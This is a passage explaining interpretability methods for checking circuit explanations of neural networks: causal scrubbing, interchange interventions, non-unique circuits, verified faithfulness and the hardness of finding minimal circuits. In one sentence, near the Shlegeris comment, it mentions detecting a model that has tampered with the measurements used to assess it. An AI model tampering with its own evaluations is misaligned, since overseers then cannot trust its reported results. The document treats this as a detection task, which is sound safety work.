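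Completeness gives some evidence that the model uses the circuit, because it compares how the circuit and the full model get worse when both lose the same parts. But this evidence is indirect, because a complete circuit must also include backups, which do little in normal runs.

The three tests evaluate which parts belong in a circuit, not what algorithm those parts carry out. The scores would be the same whatever roles someone assigned to the parts. Wang and colleagues therefore needed separate evidence for their three-step algorithm, such as the check that name movers copy whichever name they attend to.

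### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

The interchange interventions that Gupta and colleagues used to train networks with built-in circuits can also test whether an existing network works internally as a proposed algorithm does. The researcher runs both the network and the algorithm on a base prompt, replaces an internal value in each with the corresponding value from a source prompt, and checks whether the two still give the same answer.

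Suppose a simplified IOI network has one component, S, that steers the name mover away from the repeated name. Two hypotheses about S give the right answer on every ordinary prompt:

- **Name:** S records which name occurs twice, and the name mover copies the other one.
- **Position:** S records whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover copies from the other place.

The base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and S in fact records position.

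| Source of S | Name hypothesis predicts | Position hypothesis predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went… John gave" | Mary | John | John |
| "When John and Mary went… Mary gave" | John | Mary | Mary |

In the first row, John is the repeated name in both the source and the base. If S recorded the name, the swap would change nothing, but the answer changes to "John", which refutes the name hypothesis. In the second row, the repeated name comes second in both prompts, so the position hypothesis predicts no change, and the answer stays the same.

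Wang and colleagues found that reversing either the position or the name information in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference, so these heads must encode both.

The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings, and later applied it to computer vision. The method is limited because someone has to choose which matches between components and variables to test, and if they choose the wrong ones, they may miss a structure that is present.

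### Causal scrubbing: every permitted swap at once

A single swap tests one step of an algorithm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis in one experiment by making all the swaps that it permits. The hypothesis consists of the network's graph, a smaller graph for the algorithm, and a map from each step of the algorithm to a component. The procedure works backwards from the output:

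1. Choose a random reference prompt.
2. For each important component that feeds the output, choose another prompt at random from those on which the matching step of the algorithm has the same value as on the reference prompt.
3. For all the unimportant components that feed the output, take the activations from a single random prompt.
4. Do the same for the inputs of each important component, with its newly chosen prompt as the reference, and continue back to the input.
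5. Run the network on this mixture, measure its performance, and average over many reference prompts.

Redwood Research illustrates the idea with a network that receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results with an OR, while component C and the third number are irrelevant.

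The reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes. D can come from any other input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), where A's check succeeds and B's fails. So A can come from (4, 1, 9), B from (2, 3, 5) and C from any input. None of the reference numbers remain, but the answer should still be yes. If A responded to something else, such as the sum of all three numbers, some of these swaps would change the answer and performance would fall.

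In practice, hypotheses fail to varying degrees. Redwood Research tested one about a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. Redwood scored it on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss when the labels are shuffled.

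| Part of the hypothesis tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What all three heads check, and how the first two get their information | 88% |
| What all three heads check, and how the third gets its information | 84% |
| All of it | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because each detail permits more swaps. A run of the full version combines activations from up to 51 inputs. So some of the details must be wrong or missing, even though the general outline accounts for most of the performance.

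Induction heads are usually said to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a two-layer, attention-only language model, a hypothesis based on this account recovered only 35% of the performance on web text. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by adding pathways to the hypothesis. For example, the revised version lets the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and gives special treatment to three earlier heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

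### What a pass leaves open

A wrong hypothesis can pass if two features always occur together. Suppose that Mary comes first and John second in every prompt. Then "John is repeated" and "the second name is repeated" are true of the same prompts, so both hypotheses about S permit the same swaps and get the same score. Adding prompts with John first and Mary second separates the two hypotheses, so a pass is more informative when the prompts are more varied.

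Errors can also offset each other, as they did in Wang and colleagues' naive circuit. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that leaves out the negative name movers. This omission raises its score, and the gain can hide the loss from missing another pathway.

Swapping can even improve the network when the hypothesis ignores a real correlation. Suppose two signals are each 1 or −1 and always have the same sign, so their sum is 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If scrubbing takes them from different prompts, the sum is 0 half of the time and its variance falls to 2. If the sum is only interference that makes the network less accurate, the lower variance makes the scrubbed network more accurate.

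As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis, choosing the ones that change the score most. If the original hypothesis covers everything that matters, these additions should change the score little.

The method can't run some tests because it only swaps activations between inputs with exactly equal values. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, for example, the method can't swap an activation for 0.70 with one for 0.71. Testing a detailed hypothesis about natural text may also require a second prompt that isn't in the dataset.

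### Several perfect explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could try every explanation and count how many passed the tests. The networks were trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. The paper distinguishes two search strategies. Researchers can find a circuit first and then work out what it computes, as Wang and colleagues did, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that match it. This paper is separate from the group's study of how much EAP-IG's circuits vary.

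Neither strategy led to a single answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises the results as showing that structurally different circuits, different interpretations and different alignments between algorithm and network could all satisfy current criteria at the same time. The search was exhaustive, so stopping too early can't explain this.

A network for XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, shows how a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. It has two hidden units:

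h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),
k = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),
output = h − 2k.

| Inputs | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a logical interpretation, h computes OR, k computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". In an arithmetic interpretation, h is the number of ones, k is the number of ones beyond the first, and the output is h minus twice k. Both interpretations describe all four cases correctly.

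Swapping activations separates the two interpretations only if the test is strict enough. OR is true for both (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the logical interpretation allows h from a run on (1, 1) to replace h in a run on (0, 1). This swap changes the output from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changes it from 0 to −1. If the test only checks whether the network answers yes, meaning an output above 0.5, neither swap changes the answer and the logical interpretation passes. The logical interpretation fails if the test compares the output values themselves. The arithmetic interpretation passes either way because it only allows swaps between inputs with the same count, and these have the same h.

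Some interpretations differ only in their labels. We could say that h computes OR, with a positive value meaning true, or NOR, with zero meaning true. The same choice exists for k, which gives four versions of the logical interpretation. A circuit with ten such units would have 1,024. No swap can distinguish these versions because they treat the same inputs as equivalent, but they all describe the same mechanism. A large number of interpretations can therefore exaggerate how much is in doubt.

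### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that larger networks may allow fewer explanations. Two explanations of a two-input Boolean function could differ on just four cases, whereas a language model produces a probability for every token on an unlimited number of prompts. But a larger network also has more subgraphs and more redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different circuits with interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so size alone did not remove the problem there.

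The paper compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. It interprets the edges that appeared only in circuits for common or rare words as by-products of the search, not as adaptations to those words. On that view, the different circuits share the same mechanism, which is less troubling than two incompatible mechanisms that both fit.

Stricter criteria could also narrow the set, as comparing exact outputs did for XOR. They would help less with interchangeable edges. If two edges always carry the same signal to the same place, no test of the network's behaviour gives a reason to prefer one.

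Several explanations can also be true at different levels. "At least one input is 1" follows from a count of the ones, so the logical interpretation of h is a coarser version of the arithmetic one. Someone who only needs to predict yes or no can use either. This argument works when one explanation follows from the other, but it doesn't reconcile two circuits that compute the same answer in different ways.

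On the most pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) take roughly this view in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They want short descriptions that answer questions about the network and about the effects of intervening on it, and they classify circuits by which of these questions each kind helps answer.

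Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, goes further in a later comment on Redwood Research's post. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models, and he doubts that anyone will. He reports that causal scrubbing gave mediocre results on IOI, and that its negative results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He advises judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it. A reply points out that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one for modular arithmetic.

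Judging circuits by their usefulness still requires choosing a purpose, because circuits that are equally useful for one purpose may not be for another. An IOI circuit without backup heads may adequately describe normal runs, but someone who used it to predict the effect of removing the name movers would wrongly expect the behaviour to collapse.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Every faithfulness score so far comes from a finite sample of prompts and ablation values, so the circuit might fail on a prompt or value outside that sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove faithfulness across a whole region using neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range.

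Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), and a circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 0.5 the second term is zero, so the circuit matches the network exactly. For every x from 0 to 1, x − 0.9 is between −0.9 and 0.1, so the second term is never larger than 0.1. This proves that the circuit is within 0.1 of the network over the whole range. It isn't within 0.05, because at x = 1 the difference is 0.1.

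Hadad and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, each with a tolerance δ for the difference between the circuit's output and the network's:

- **Input robustness:** the difference is at most δ for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. The ablation values are fixed.
- **Patching robustness:** for each of a set of reference inputs, the difference is at most δ for every combination of values that the complement takes on some input in a region.

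A verifier normally examines one network, so the method joins the full network and the circuit into a larger one that produces both outputs, then bounds the difference between those outputs. For input robustness, the full network and the circuit share an input. For patching robustness, the full network has its own input, which can be anywhere in the region, and supplies the values for the components outside the circuit.

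The experiments used standard image classifiers. The circuits were made up of neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns, for the other three datasets. Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search with and without proofs and checked how many of the circuits found without proofs were robust over the whole region. The time is the average for the search with proofs.

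| Dataset | Ordinary circuits robust to input changes | Time with proofs | Ordinary circuits robust to ablation values (zero / mean) | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 58.0% / 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 46.4% / 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 38.0% / 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 57.1% / 63.3% | 3 minutes |

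The search with proofs achieved 100% robustness in every case because it deletes a part only after proving that the smaller circuit is still robust. Its circuits were at most slightly larger than those from the ordinary searches. For input robustness on MNIST, the average size rose from 12.6 neurons to 15.8, while for patching robustness it was lower than with either ordinary method. The main drawback is that the search with proofs takes longer than the ordinary searches, which took less than a second.

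In these experiments, more than half of the ordinary circuits usually failed somewhere in the region despite passing on the sample, which is direct evidence that the doubt about sampling is justified. But each proof applies only to the chosen region, tolerance and type of intervention. The regions surround particular images, so a proof does not cover every handwritten digit. Current verifiers also can't handle the largest models. Language adds another difficulty, because most points between two token embeddings do not correspond to any text.

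### Four grades of minimality

Like a faithfulness score, a proof of faithfulness means little without some limit on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and illustrate them with a network of six nodes that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. With ⊕ for XOR, the nodes are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The network combines all six nodes with XOR. Equal bits cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes is x₂ for all four possible inputs. The nodes have 64 subsets, few enough to check by hand, and 16 are faithful.

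| Grade | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit | all six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | 1 |

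The circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal because removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it. Removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves a faithful circuit, so the original circuit is not subset-minimal. Niels and Iván exposed the same weakness in Wang and colleagues' test with their network that has the constants −1 and +1.

In this example, checking four inputs fully proves faithfulness, but the five subset-minimal circuits still compute x₂ in two different ways. The circuit with only v₁ copies it from the input, while v₂ and v₄ recover it by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. Testing more inputs or using a stronger verifier can't distinguish between the two methods, because both are correct on every input.

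Choosing the smallest circuit picks out v₁ because of a preference for short explanations. This doesn't show that the network relies on v₁ more than on the other nodes. In the full network, removing any one of the first five nodes changes the output for some inputs.

### When a greedy search finds a minimal circuit

On this network, a greedy search like ACDC's returns five nodes when one would be enough. It starts with all six nodes and tests them in order. It can't remove any of the first five, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. It removes only v₆, and a second pass removes nothing more.

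The search goes wrong because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit with v₁ alone is faithful, but adding v₂ makes it output x₁ ⊕ x₂. Hadad and colleagues call a criterion monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful one is also faithful.

With a monotonic criterion, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit, and let p be a part of C that is not in the smaller circuit. When the search tested p, the remaining graph contained all of C, so it would still have contained the smaller circuit without p. By monotonicity, the graph without p would have been faithful, and the search would have deleted p. But p is in C, so C contains no smaller faithful circuit.

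Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic, since adding a negative name mover can take a circuit further from the model. The proofs offer a way to obtain a criterion that is. Hadad and colleagues show that requiring both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions:

- The region for ablation values includes the region for inputs.
- Any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region for ablation values is itself among the combinations that the guarantee covers.

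Roughly, when a part moves from the complement into the circuit, it takes a value that the patching guarantee already covers. The condition about mixtures doesn't always hold, because two units that have the same value on every real input can have different values in a mixture.

Subset-minimal circuits can still be larger than necessary. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts, at least one of which must be in every faithful circuit. Suppose a network needs part C and at least one of A and B. Then C alone is a blocking set, and so is the pair A and B. The smallest selections that include a part from each blocking set are C with A and C with B, and these are the smallest faithful circuits. With a monotonic criterion, this method always finds the smallest circuits if all the blocking sets are known.

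The example also has two smallest circuits of the same size, so even the strictest grade of minimality does not guarantee a unique answer.

Hadad and colleagues looked only for blocking sets of up to three parts. An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Some circuits from the greedy search matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Others were larger than the bound, so a smaller one might exist. The blocking-set method was the slowest they compared.

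### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues show that, for networks made of MLP layers, an algorithm that finds the smallest faithful subgraph without trying every subgraph is unlikely to exist. The huge number of subgraphs doesn't prove this on its own, because a clever algorithm can sometimes find the best option without checking all of them.

One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input when every other neuron is set to zero. This problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Using patched activations instead of zeros does not make the problem easy.

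Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is probably even harder. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for an input on which it fails.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to it as desired in proportion to its size. Counting the faithful circuits is also hard, so an exhaustive count like the one by Méloux and colleagues is feasible only in very small networks.

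Another approach is to look for neurons that matter whichever faithful circuit is the right one. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. In the six-node example, v₁, v₂ and v₃ form such a set, because no combination of the other three nodes outputs x₂. Removing a necessary circuit always breaks the behaviour, even in a network with many backups, but finding a small one is also NP-hard.

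By contrast, a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy to find. Suppose someone removes neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so at some step the circuit must stop being faithful. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the sequence that contains the change, can find such a step among 1,024 neurons with about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

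Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain ACDC's mixed results. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can be interesting, but they may contain superfluous parts or be faithful only on the prompts used to find them.

These are worst-case results, so the smallest circuit may still be easy to find in particular networks. Training might produce structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also leave open whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of any size (one with no smaller faithful circuit inside it). The greedy search with a monotonic criterion finds one by testing each part once, but in Hadad and colleagues' version each test is a proof that can take a long time.
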